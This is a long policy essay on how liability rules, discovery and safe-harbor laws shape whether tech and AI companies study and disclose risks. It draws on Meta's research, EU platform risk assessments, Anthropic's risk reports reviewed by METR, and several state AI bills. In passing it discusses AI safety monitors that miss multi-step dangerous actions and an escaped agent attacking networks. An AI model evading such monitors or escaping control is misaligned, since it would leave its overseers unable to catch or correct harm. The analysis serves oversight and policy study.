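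How far this changes behaviour depends on how much harm the directive covers. Only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use professionally. If the customer whose records the agent wiped is a business, it must rely on its contract or on other national law. In the example, a company that expects to pay for less than 40% of the harm it causes goes back to not testing, and every weak claim that a court rejects lowers the share it expects to pay.

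European courts also rarely award punitive damages, which keeps *k* close to 1. A developer may therefore have less reason to fear its own test results in a Munich court than in a Los Angeles one. No court has yet applied the directive, so this is a prediction based on its text.

### What Meta did about its research

The best evidence on whether companies think this way comes from Meta. In September 2021, when it was still called Facebook, the *Wall Street Journal* published a series of articles based on internal research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. Fortune's *What Facebook is hiding from us* (2021) listed some of the findings, including that Instagram made body image problems worse for a third of teenage girls.

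Fortune also wrote that 13% of British users said Instagram made them feel suicidal. The leaked slide gave that percentage only for teenagers who had already reported suicidal thoughts. The error made Facebook look much worse than the study did, and it gave a new example to anyone at the company who believed outsiders would misread its research.

Before the leak, senators asked Facebook for the research, and the company told them that it was "kept confidential to promote frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally". The judge in *Bredice* accepted a similar argument for hospital reviews. Within days of the leak, Facebook's chief executive was considering whether to do the research at all.

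#### Zuckerberg's email

Mark Zuckerberg asked his senior managers that month whether the company should stop studying mental health harms to its users, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026). The recipients included Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, and Nick Clegg, the head of global affairs. He pointed to Apple, which did not seem to study such questions, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*.

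Zuckerberg also mentioned Apple's plan to scan photos uploaded to iCloud for child abuse images. The plan had caused an outcry, and Apple later dropped it. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* reports that managers then discussed restricting sensitive studies to a central group, paying outsiders to do them, or disbanding some teams. They favoured the central group. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

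Zuckerberg's reasoning matches the second rule in the example, with public criticism in place of damages. The company that looked for problems got more blame than one that looked for fewer. But he was reacting to a leak and a week of bad press, so the email is good evidence that exposure can make an executive want to know less, and only indirect evidence about lawsuits. He also asked a question rather than giving an order, and Meta did not stop the research.

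#### The virtual-reality studies

Control of the research may have changed. In September 2025, the *Washington Post* reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children who used its virtual-reality headsets. They said that after the 2021 leak, company lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block studies on sensitive subjects. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the day after the *Post*'s report.

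In one account, researchers in Germany interviewed a mother who believed her sons did not talk to strangers in virtual reality. Her teenage son told the researchers that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his manager ordered the team to delete the recording and the written record of what the teenager had said.

Meta said the employees had combined a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and wellbeing, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

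The last point may explain why a recording was deleted, but not why nobody could have kept an anonymous note that a child under ten had met this danger. The count of 180 studies shows that Meta did not simply stop doing research, but it doesn't show which proposals the lawyers narrowed or rejected. A D.C. judge had found legal advice of that kind in the four documents she read.

#### The March 2026 verdicts

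Two juries then ruled against Meta within days of each other. In New Mexico, jurors found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. They awarded $6 million, including punitive damages.

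Internal research featured in both trials. In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyers used Project MYST, the same study that lawyers had discussed in the disputed D.C. documents. It surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents and found that parental supervision did little to curb teenagers' compulsive use of social media. The finding hurt Meta because the company had promoted parental controls as a safeguard. In New Mexico, the state used employees' estimates and warnings about harm to children, and Zuckerberg's email about doing less research also came out in that case.

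But both cases relied on more than the studies. New Mexico's investigators set up accounts posing as children and recorded what happened on them, and the Los Angeles jury heard from the plaintiff and from executives. Jurors did not have to say which evidence persuaded them. Meta might well have lost in New Mexico with no research in its files, because the undercover accounts would still have contradicted its assurances.

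In the example's terms, Meta's research probably raised *k* without creating the liability. The plaintiffs' main complaint was that Meta had found problems and done too little about them. The jury would have seen different documents from a company that had studied the same harms and then changed its product. Lawyers who advise other companies may not read the verdicts that carefully, and they will have seen the settlement of about $17 billion that followed in August.

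### Have AI companies stopped looking?

No public evidence so far shows that an AI company has cancelled or declined to start a study of harm because it feared a lawsuit. The available evidence mostly shows research continuing.

AI companies were testing their models for dangerous behaviour before it was clear that anyone could sue them over it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) compared the behaviours that testers look for, such as false accusations of crime and instructions for making weapons, with what US law might punish, and found many obstacles to holding a company liable for what its model writes. By then, OpenAI had already published test results showing that early versions of GPT-4 readily answered questions about how to kill as many people as possible for a dollar. The company was not testing under the threat of damages, so it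 must have had another reason to test.

OpenAI also published an unwelcome finding during a lawsuit. In October 2025, two months after Adam Raine's parents sued, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A company that followed the logic of the second rule would not have produced the estimate, let alone released it. Publishing it may have helped OpenAI show that it was measuring the problem and improving its answers, but it also meant that every later plaintiff could quote the figure.

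Evidence of suppression is weaker and concerns a different motive. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that at least two employees had left OpenAI's economic research team amid complaints that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of that research. The concerns were about the company's public image and its role as an advocate for AI, and nobody mentioned liability.

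None of this is strong evidence that fear of lawsuits has had no effect. Studies that nobody starts leave almost no record, and Zuckerberg's email took more than four years to become public, after several governments had sued. If OpenAI's managers exchanged a similar message after the Raine case, lawyers in one of the current suits would probably be the first outsiders to read it.

### The 7D effect

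Casper and colleagues think that regulators can reverse the incentive against safety research. They list 15 requirements for AI developers and governments, nine of which oblige developers to document something, such as internal risk assessments or the procedure for shutting a model down. One of the others would make these documents available in full to government authorities and in redacted form to the public. Another would let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of similar developers.

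They expect such a regime to push developers into finding and fixing dangers, and call this the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds" (7D) effect.

If courts can compare a company's safety testing with its competitors', a missing test can hurt the company's case as much as a bad result, so the company has a reason to test. In a February 2025 comparison of seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, none expressly gave its courts this power. In an ordinary negligence case, American jurors can already hear evidence of what other companies do, but the plaintiff's lawyers have to get the competitors' documents first, and the competitors will object that they contain trade secrets.

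There is good evidence that companies suppress records of danger when they already expect a lawsuit, as after a data breach. The evidence that they suppress research is weaker. Most of the lawyers who discouraged reports after a breach still favoured security assessments before one, and Meta kept studying teenagers while its lawyers argued about the wording.

#### Disclosure without testing

Requiring companies to disclose what they learn about their products' risks can lead them to do less research. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company with bad news keeps quiet. Buyers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell whether the company found bad news or never looked, so silence hurts it less than disclosure would. If disclosure is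 compulsory, the company can't hide bad news, so the information is worth less to it and fewer companies look.

Compulsory disclosure can therefore leave the public knowing less. When disclosure is voluntary, companies test more and find more good news, which they publish. In the model, this can outweigh the bad news they hide. The result disappears under strict liability, because buyers don't need to know the risk if the company will always compensate them.

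This is a problem for the 7D effect, but the model leaves out the main reason to test an AI system, which is to find dangers and fix them. In its basic version, a company cannot repair a dangerous product, so test results only help customers decide whether to buy it. The model also leaves out people who never bought the product, such as the owners of a network that an escaped agent attacks. If repairs matter more than purchases, a rule that reduces testing does more harm, and one that compels it more good, than the model implies.

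Polinsky and Shavell point to the remedy, arguing that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should also make them disclose what they find. Casper and colleagues' proposal avoids the simplest version of the problem because it includes a duty to carry out risk assessments. A law that only required developers to publish any assessments they had would not avoid it.

#### Who chooses the test

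Governments don't always specify the right tests, though. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. A bicycle company that does only what the rule requires will have complete records but won't know whether its brakes work for a heavier rider.

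For AI models the gap would be wider, because the dangerous behaviour changes with each generation. A rule written last year might require the company to test its monitor only on single dangerous actions. The monitor would pass, and the company's file would meet every requirement without showing the multi-step actions that the monitor misses. Only a company that tested beyond the rule would discover them, and its record would then look worse than that of a competitor that did the minimum.

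The 7D effect depends on how a court compares companies' test results. Suppose two companies have monitors that each miss 20% of dangerous actions. One company records 12 misses in its tests. The other runs only five trials, which gives it about a one-in-three chance of recording no misses at all. A jury that compares 12 misses with none will favour the second company, unless somebody explains that five trials are too few to show that the monitor is reliable. To reward diligence, a judge would have to consider how many tests each company ran and how hard they were before comparing the number of misses.

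## Published risk reports compared with internal records

A court can weigh the monitor's 12 misses only if someone outside the company learns about them. Outsiders usually see only the published report and can't check it against internal records. Social media is an exception, because the EU makes the largest platforms publish risk assessments, and US lawsuits have forced several of those companies to hand over internal research on the same risks.

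The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess each year how their services might cause harm, including to children, and to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. They must publish the assessments but may remove confidential information first.

### What four companies told the EU

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published two comparisons in 2026. In the first, *Measuring Risk*, Chapman and Steinberg (2026) searched documents from US lawsuits over harm to teenagers for evidence that people used the safeguards Meta and TikTok described in their 2025 EU assessments, and that those safeguards worked. In July, *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) did the same for YouTube and for Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

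| Safeguard | What the company told the EU in 2025 | What the US court files contain |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's screen-time breaks | One of several screen-time tools, with few details on whether they work | About 1.5% of users had turned them on |
| Instagram's parental supervision | Parents can see a teenager's screen time and set controls | 0.38% of young US users had enrolled by March 2025 |
| Snapchat's Family Center for parents | More than 40 mentions, but no enrolment figure | 0.33% of teenage users had enrolled |
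| YouTube's break and bedtime reminders | On by default for users under 18 | In a discussion of goals for 2025, staff did not know whether the reminders worked |

Chapman and Steinberg conclude that often fewer than 2% of minors used the main safety tools. TikTok's 1.5% figure covers users of all ages, but according to another of its documents, 0.62% of minors had turned on break videos.

Tools that few people use can't do much about a risk to millions. If a break reminder halved the time that 1.5% of users spent on TikTok, and those users were typical, total use would fall by less than 1%. Default settings reach far more people. TikTok turned on a daily limit reminder by default in 2023, and its adoption rate ranged from 77% to 91% between January 2024 and January 2025.

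Before Meta launched Take a Break, an optional Instagram reminder, its staff predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it. After the launch, 0.4% turned it on. Meta did not mention the reminder in its EU assessment, so the forecast doesn't contradict anything it told the EU. But the forecast and the result show that Meta could predict and measure how many people would use a safeguard, and could have given the EU such figures for the parental controls it did mention.

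TikTok also limited how far its screen-time tools could reduce use. According to a complaint by Kentucky, an executive was willing to accept a 5% drop in the time minors and excessive users spent on the app, and product teams then checked the tools against that figure. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on TikTok, so a 5% cut would be about 12 minutes. In a test, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 on weekends. TikTok might answer that the limit was a point for consulting managers, not a ban on larger cuts. Even so, a regulator deciding whether the tools were "effective" would want to know about the limit.

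According to an internal Snap message, the goal of the first version of Family Center was "to have a feature we can point regulators, interested parents ...". Snap left some features out of its EU assessment, including Streaks, which counts the consecutive days on which two friends have messaged each other. A Snap engineering document described the result of Streaks as "a compulsive behavioral pattern".

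YouTube's staff had much of the data they needed to study their reminders. A 2019 strategy document recorded that 7% of teenagers watched after midnight on school nights, and that 30% of the young people surveyed said YouTube had cut into their sleep. But staff wrote that they "haven't looked too deeply" into whether the reminders worked.

### How far to trust the comparison

Much of the evidence comes from plaintiffs' briefs and from experts the plaintiffs hired. The companies say they have not had a full chance to present other evidence or explain the data. Snap's 0.33%, for example, comes from a plaintiffs' brief that gives no date, and the underlying exhibit is still sealed.

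Figures in two expert reports from the TikTok litigation also conflict. One report puts nearly 9 million US minors above 3.5 hours a day, and the other puts 10 million users above six hours. Chapman and Steinberg presume that the second group are also US minors, but the figures can't both be right for the same population and period.

The documents mostly describe American users, whereas the assessments concern Europeans. Snap told the EU that its services were "not primarily directed at or used by minors", although its head of product research had called teenagers "our core audience". Snap's chief executive testified that teenagers make up about 20% of its daily users, so the EU statement could be narrowly true and still give a poor idea of the company's priorities.

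In December 2021, Snap identified more than 43 million accounts that might belong to children under 13 and deleted 2,430 underage accounts. Those numbers are alarming, but they are too old to show how well Snap checked ages in 2025.

EU regulators may also have known more than the public. Snap blacked out its measurements of how common self-harm content was and how long minors spent on each feature in the assessment it published. Comparing internal records with the published version can't show what regulators received in confidence.

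These problems cast more doubt on particular numbers than on the main finding. The published assessments lack figures on whether the safeguards work, and anyone can confirm this, whichever documents the plaintiffs chose.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil liberties organisation, found similar faults without using internal documents. It compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 risk assessments from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X with the law's requirements and with established standards for assessing effects on human rights. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) summarises the review.

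They found five faults:

- vague statements about risk
- too little attention to fundamental rights
- missing or irrelevant data
- no clear account of how consulting outsiders had changed anything
- neglect of differences between EU countries and languages

Many of the reports were more than 100 pages long, and the reviewers asked whether they were "tick-box exercises". The reviewers focused on rights such as free expression, so their review supports the finding about missing evidence more than the finding about teenagers' safety tools.

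### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

For AI companies, the closest comparison comes from METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the catastrophic risks from its models, including the risk that AI will greatly speed up AI research, which its *Risk Report* (2026) covered in August. Anthropic let METR read a private version of that report as well as the public one.

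In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa (2026) reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

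In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out a doubt that Anthropic had recorded. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small, but it matters a good deal whether readers think the company is safely below that speed or may already have passed it.

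METR (2026) judged in May that the section on this risk in Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. Rewording the report would not have been enough to fix these problems.

Anthropic also volunteered some unwelcome facts in August. A security blogger noted in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and had to revise its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. His praise assumed that the company had not silently left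 out anything worse.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

On 5 November, the same day as its review, METR published a wider study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Over eleven weeks, Anthropic had given METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal metrics on how its models were trained, and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

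METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential details that might help competitors speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

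The remaining evidence leaves a lot of room for disagreement. On Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark score, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR had secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than leaving evidence out without saying so, because readers at least know where to be cautious and what to ask for.

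### Liability, secrecy or vague rules

A company might leave something out of a public report because it fears a lawsuit, a competitor could use the information, or nobody told it what to include. These reasons can overlap, but they should lead to different omissions.

| Main reason | What the company would leave out | When the gap would shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of liability | Facts that help a plaintiff, even old ones of no use to competitors | If the law stopped plaintiffs from using the report |
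| Commercial secrecy | Facts that help a competitor, whether or not they embarrass the company | As the information went out of date, or if regulators could read it in confidence |
| Vague rules | Good and bad figures alike | If the regulator named the figures to report |

Commercial secrecy is a weak explanation for most of the social media omissions, since a competitor would gain little by learning that 0.33% of teenagers had enrolled in Family Center. There is better evidence that vague rules were the cause. TikTok apparently left out its most flattering adoption figure, the 77% to 91% for daily reminders, along with the poor ones. Snap faced the same kind of lawsuits as Meta and TikTok, but cited more research and more of its own measurements than they did. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law also blamed unclear expectations, and asked the European Commission to specify the data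 that platforms must disclose.

Vague rules allowed the companies to leave the figures out, and fear of lawsuits gave them a reason to. They wrote the 2025 assessments while hundreds of US cases were pending, and anyone suing Meta in California can download what it told the EU. TikTok's lawyers might also have seen that publishing one good adoption figure would invite questions about the rest.

The Commission could test this by requiring every platform to report how many minors use each safety tool. If the companies complied without resistance, vague rules were probably the main problem. If they gave the numbers to the Commission but redacted them from the public version, secrecy or fear of private lawsuits would be a more likely explanation. Researchers could also compare the four companies' assessments with those of large platforms that face few such lawsuits, such as Wikipedia or the clothing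 retailer Zalando.

Commercial secrecy is the best explanation for what Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that Anthropic's research was speeding up, which a plaintiff or a worried legislator could use, but removed supporting details that might help competitors. In an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but had made no redactions, even though California is suing OpenAI over failures of this kind. The contrast suggests that secrecy was the motive but doesn't prove it, because the review was short and relied only on the internal report, so it may have contained fewer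 secrets.

Outsiders could check the secrecy explanation in two ways. If Anthropic published the redacted figures once they were too old to help anyone, that would support its account. A reviewer who had seen the full text could also judge whether each redaction would help a competitor or merely embarrass the company. METR (2025) did something similar for an earlier Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance by the reasons the company had given publicly.

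None of the three reasons explains the August wording well. Telling readers that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two would have given competitors no method to copy. Fear of liability should have led Anthropic to include the doubt, because California's SB 53 penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk. And Anthropic could have reported a doubt it had already written down without a rule requiring it to. The company may have wanted to simplify a long report, or been reluctant to suggest that it had crossed its own threshold. Earlier drafts of the sentence might show the reason, if they exist and a court or the company releases them.

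### What discovery exposed

Lawsuits exposed the gap between social media companies' published risk reports and their internal records, which counts in favour of discovery. Chapman and Steinberg write that the evidence they used "exists only because of discovery in litigation". Without it, critics could see that the EU assessments lacked figures, but not that Meta had forecast 99% non-use or that TikTok had set a 5% limit.

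Discovery also revealed that Snap had not done certain research. Its head of user research testified that her team had never studied users' experiences of addiction or anxiety, and its chief executive testified that the company employed no full-time mental health researchers. These facts might not appear in any document, so lawyers had to ask witnesses about them.

But discovery is slow, and it depends on someone suing over a relevant harm. YouTube's 2019 strategy document did not reach the public court file until March 2026. METR exposed the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates less than twelve weeks after the August report came out, and this did not require anyone to be injured first. METR's access depended on Anthropic's consent, though, and Anthropic could decline individual requests and redact the results.

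Congress could subpoena the full study without waiting for a lawsuit or Anthropic's permission. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors), Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the study and urged Congress to do so. Legislators could then read the redacted evidence in confidence, which would address the company's stated concern about competitors.

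## Laws that protect companies for publishing safety documents

Lawyers and outside reviewers can obtain safety information that a company would rather keep private. Legislators can also encourage companies to publish it, usually by protecting them from some of the lawsuits that the information might help people bring. How this affects companies' honesty depends on how strong the protection is and what they must do to get it.

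### Four kinds of protection

In an ordinary negligence suit, the customer whose records the agent wiped must persuade a jury that the company probably took too little care and that this caused the loss. A law can make the customer's case slightly or much harder to win.

Immunity is the strongest protection, because a company that meets the law's conditions doesn't owe damages even if it was careless. If the condition is that the company published a document online by a certain date, a judge can check that early and dismiss the case before the plaintiff's lawyers have seen any internal records.

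An affirmative defence can also protect a careless company from liability, but the company must prove that it qualifies, for example by showing that it followed a recognised safety standard. It will probably have to produce test logs and call witnesses, and the customer's lawyers can challenge both. In practice, immunity and affirmative defences overlap, because courts often make a defendant prove that it qualifies for immunity. Illinois courts do this when public bodies claim immunity from injury suits.

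Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that a company that met the conditions was careful unless the customer offers evidence that it wasn't. This may help the company less than it seems to. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption normally requires the other side to produce some evidence but doesn't change who must persuade the jury, and a customer suing for negligence already has to do both. The presumption may still influence jurors or lawyers negotiating a settlement, and legislators can strengthen it by requiring unusually clear evidence to overcome it.

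The weakest protection lets jurors treat a safety document as evidence that the company took care, and give it whatever weight they choose. American negligence law generally does this already.

### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). The bill would have shielded an AI developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published two safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations or $100 million of computing to train, so it would have protected only the largest developers.

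Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer whose carelessness let an agent cause $1.1 billion of damage might therefore have owed nothing, though it would have faced ordinary negligence claims if the damage had been $900 million. The customer in the monitor case could still have sued, because one company's lost records are worth far less than $1 billion.

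Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that the exclusion for intentional or reckless conduct set a very low bar, because the law typically holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. The exclusion would also have rewarded ignorance of risks. In the monitor case, for example, the company would have been more likely to keep its immunity after a billion-dollar disaster caused by the agent if nobody had run the 60 trials.

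#### The documents

The first document was a safety and security protocol, similar to the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. It had to contain "a high-level summary" of subjects such as the developer's tests, danger thresholds, cybersecurity and use of outside evaluators. The developer also had to give examples of what it might do if a model reached each threshold. The bill set no minimum standard for any of this, so a protocol describing one weak test could have qualified.

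The developer also had to have followed the protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model". The protocol had to explain how the developer would monitor for harm after release, but the bill did not clearly require the developer to do that monitoring. A developer that stopped monitoring the day after launch might have kept its immunity, unless a court found this reckless.

The second document was a transparency report, due when the model came out. It had to name the model, summarise the results of the developer's tests, and describe what the developer had done about any risks it found. Developers could redact trade secrets, "proprietary information" and anything that might compromise the model's security, and did not have to explain the redactions.

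Developers could skip both documents if they did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one they had already evaluated in a similar way. This exception would have spared them from writing near-identical reports on small updates, but it would also have rewarded them for not looking closely at what an update had changed.

#### Other ways to qualify

A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements for advanced models, or by letting a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. Complying with another state's similar framework would also have counted. The whole law would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

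Some developers might have qualified for the shield's immunity with almost no new work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, and several companies already had testing agreements with the federal government.

The bill did not provide for an auditor or regulator to review the documents. It prohibited false statements about a federal agreement but set no penalty for them. It also did not specify which side had the burden of proof on whether a developer had followed its protocol or been reckless. That burden could have decided many cases, because the evidence would have been in the developer's files.

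### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. According to PPC Land (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team argued for consistent national rules and warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the shield "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for smaller disasters and for reckless conduct. But a company's own losses are least likely to cover the damage from the biggest disasters.

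Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the bill imposed "a very weak requirement" in exchange for near-total protection from liability for extreme events. He argued that developers need the threat of liability to make them worry about those events. Supporters of a shield could cite nuclear power, where federal law limits what operators pay after an accident. Weil said that nuclear operators also face detailed safety regulation, and that scientists know much better how to prevent a reactor accident than an AI disaster.

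By mid-April, Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping protection. In May, OpenAI's Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state and national safety rules, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

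This explanation is hard to accept because SB 3444 required the documents only from developers that wanted immunity. Without the immunity provision, the bill would have required almost nothing. Transformer also notes that Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

The Illinois Senate extended the committee deadline for *SB3444* (2026) three times and then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May. The General Assembly's record shows no vote on it.

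### SB 315 and its audits

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Supporters had failed to get audits into either of those laws (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

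From 1 January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor to check that they have. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay cannot depend on the result. The developer must show them unredacted versions of the published documents but can stop them from taking notes or removing copies. The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

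SB 315 does not protect companies from private lawsuits in return for publishing safety documents. Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 315, but people keep their rights under other laws. A plaintiff could therefore use a critical audit as evidence of negligence, and a developer could use a favourable one in its defence. The law exempts incident reports and unredacted audits held by the state from public-records requests, but it contains no similar exemption from discovery.

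The auditors mostly check whether the developer followed rules it wrote itself. If a framework required only ten trials of a monitor, a developer that ran ten would pass. Still, an auditor could find out whether the developer ran them, and nobody would have been hired to check that under SB 3444.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower form of immunity in June 2025 in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It would protect AI developers when their product makes an error while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. Reckless developers would get no protection, and clients could still sue over fraud.

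To qualify for protection, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before releasing the product. The specification would include the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers and the guidance given to people who rate those answers during training. The developer would also have to warn professionals about known limitations and failures. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

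A thin document would be riskier under this bill than under SB 3444, because this bill defines a model card as a document at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". A court could compare a developer's card with its competitors' cards, much as Casper and colleagues proposed for safety documents generally. The comparison would not help if every developer published a thin card.

The bill also gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a new and material way in which its product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for later harm that the missing update causes. This gives a company a strong reason to disclose known faults quickly. But the 30 days start only on discovery, so a company that never looks for faults has no deadline.

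Lummis's bill has made no progress. AIP's page on the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action since its introduction. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, covers selected AI bills and lists only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The RISE Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January.

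### Colorado, Texas and Ohio

SB 3444 would have let each developer design the procedure that would earn it legal protection. Some states have instead tied protection to outside standards, such as the AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and offered them two kinds of protection. A company that met the Act's documentation rules would have had a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A company that broke the rules would have had an affirmative defence if it could prove that it had found and fixed the violation itself, for example through testing, and had otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent.

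No court could test how well this worked. Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the Act as unconstitutional. In May 2026, weeks before the Act was due to take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement.

The Texas law has been in force since January 2026. It bans a short list of deliberate misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves, and only the attorney general can enforce it. The law presumes that everyone took reasonable care, whether or not they published anything. A defendant escapes liability if it discovered the violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, or through an internal review while substantially complying with the NIST framework or a similar one.

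The protection for testing gives companies a reason to look for problems and write down what they find, because the test record becomes their defence. But the protection covers only claims under this law. A customer suing over the wiped records would bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the Texas provision would not stop the customer's lawyers from using the test that found the 12 misses as evidence.

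Ohio has had this kind of law the longest. Since November 2018, a company sued there over a data breach has had an affirmative defence to claims that it failed to take reasonable security measures. To use the defence, the company must have maintained and followed a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. The programme can be simpler for a small company with few resources or less sensitive data. The company does not have to publish it.

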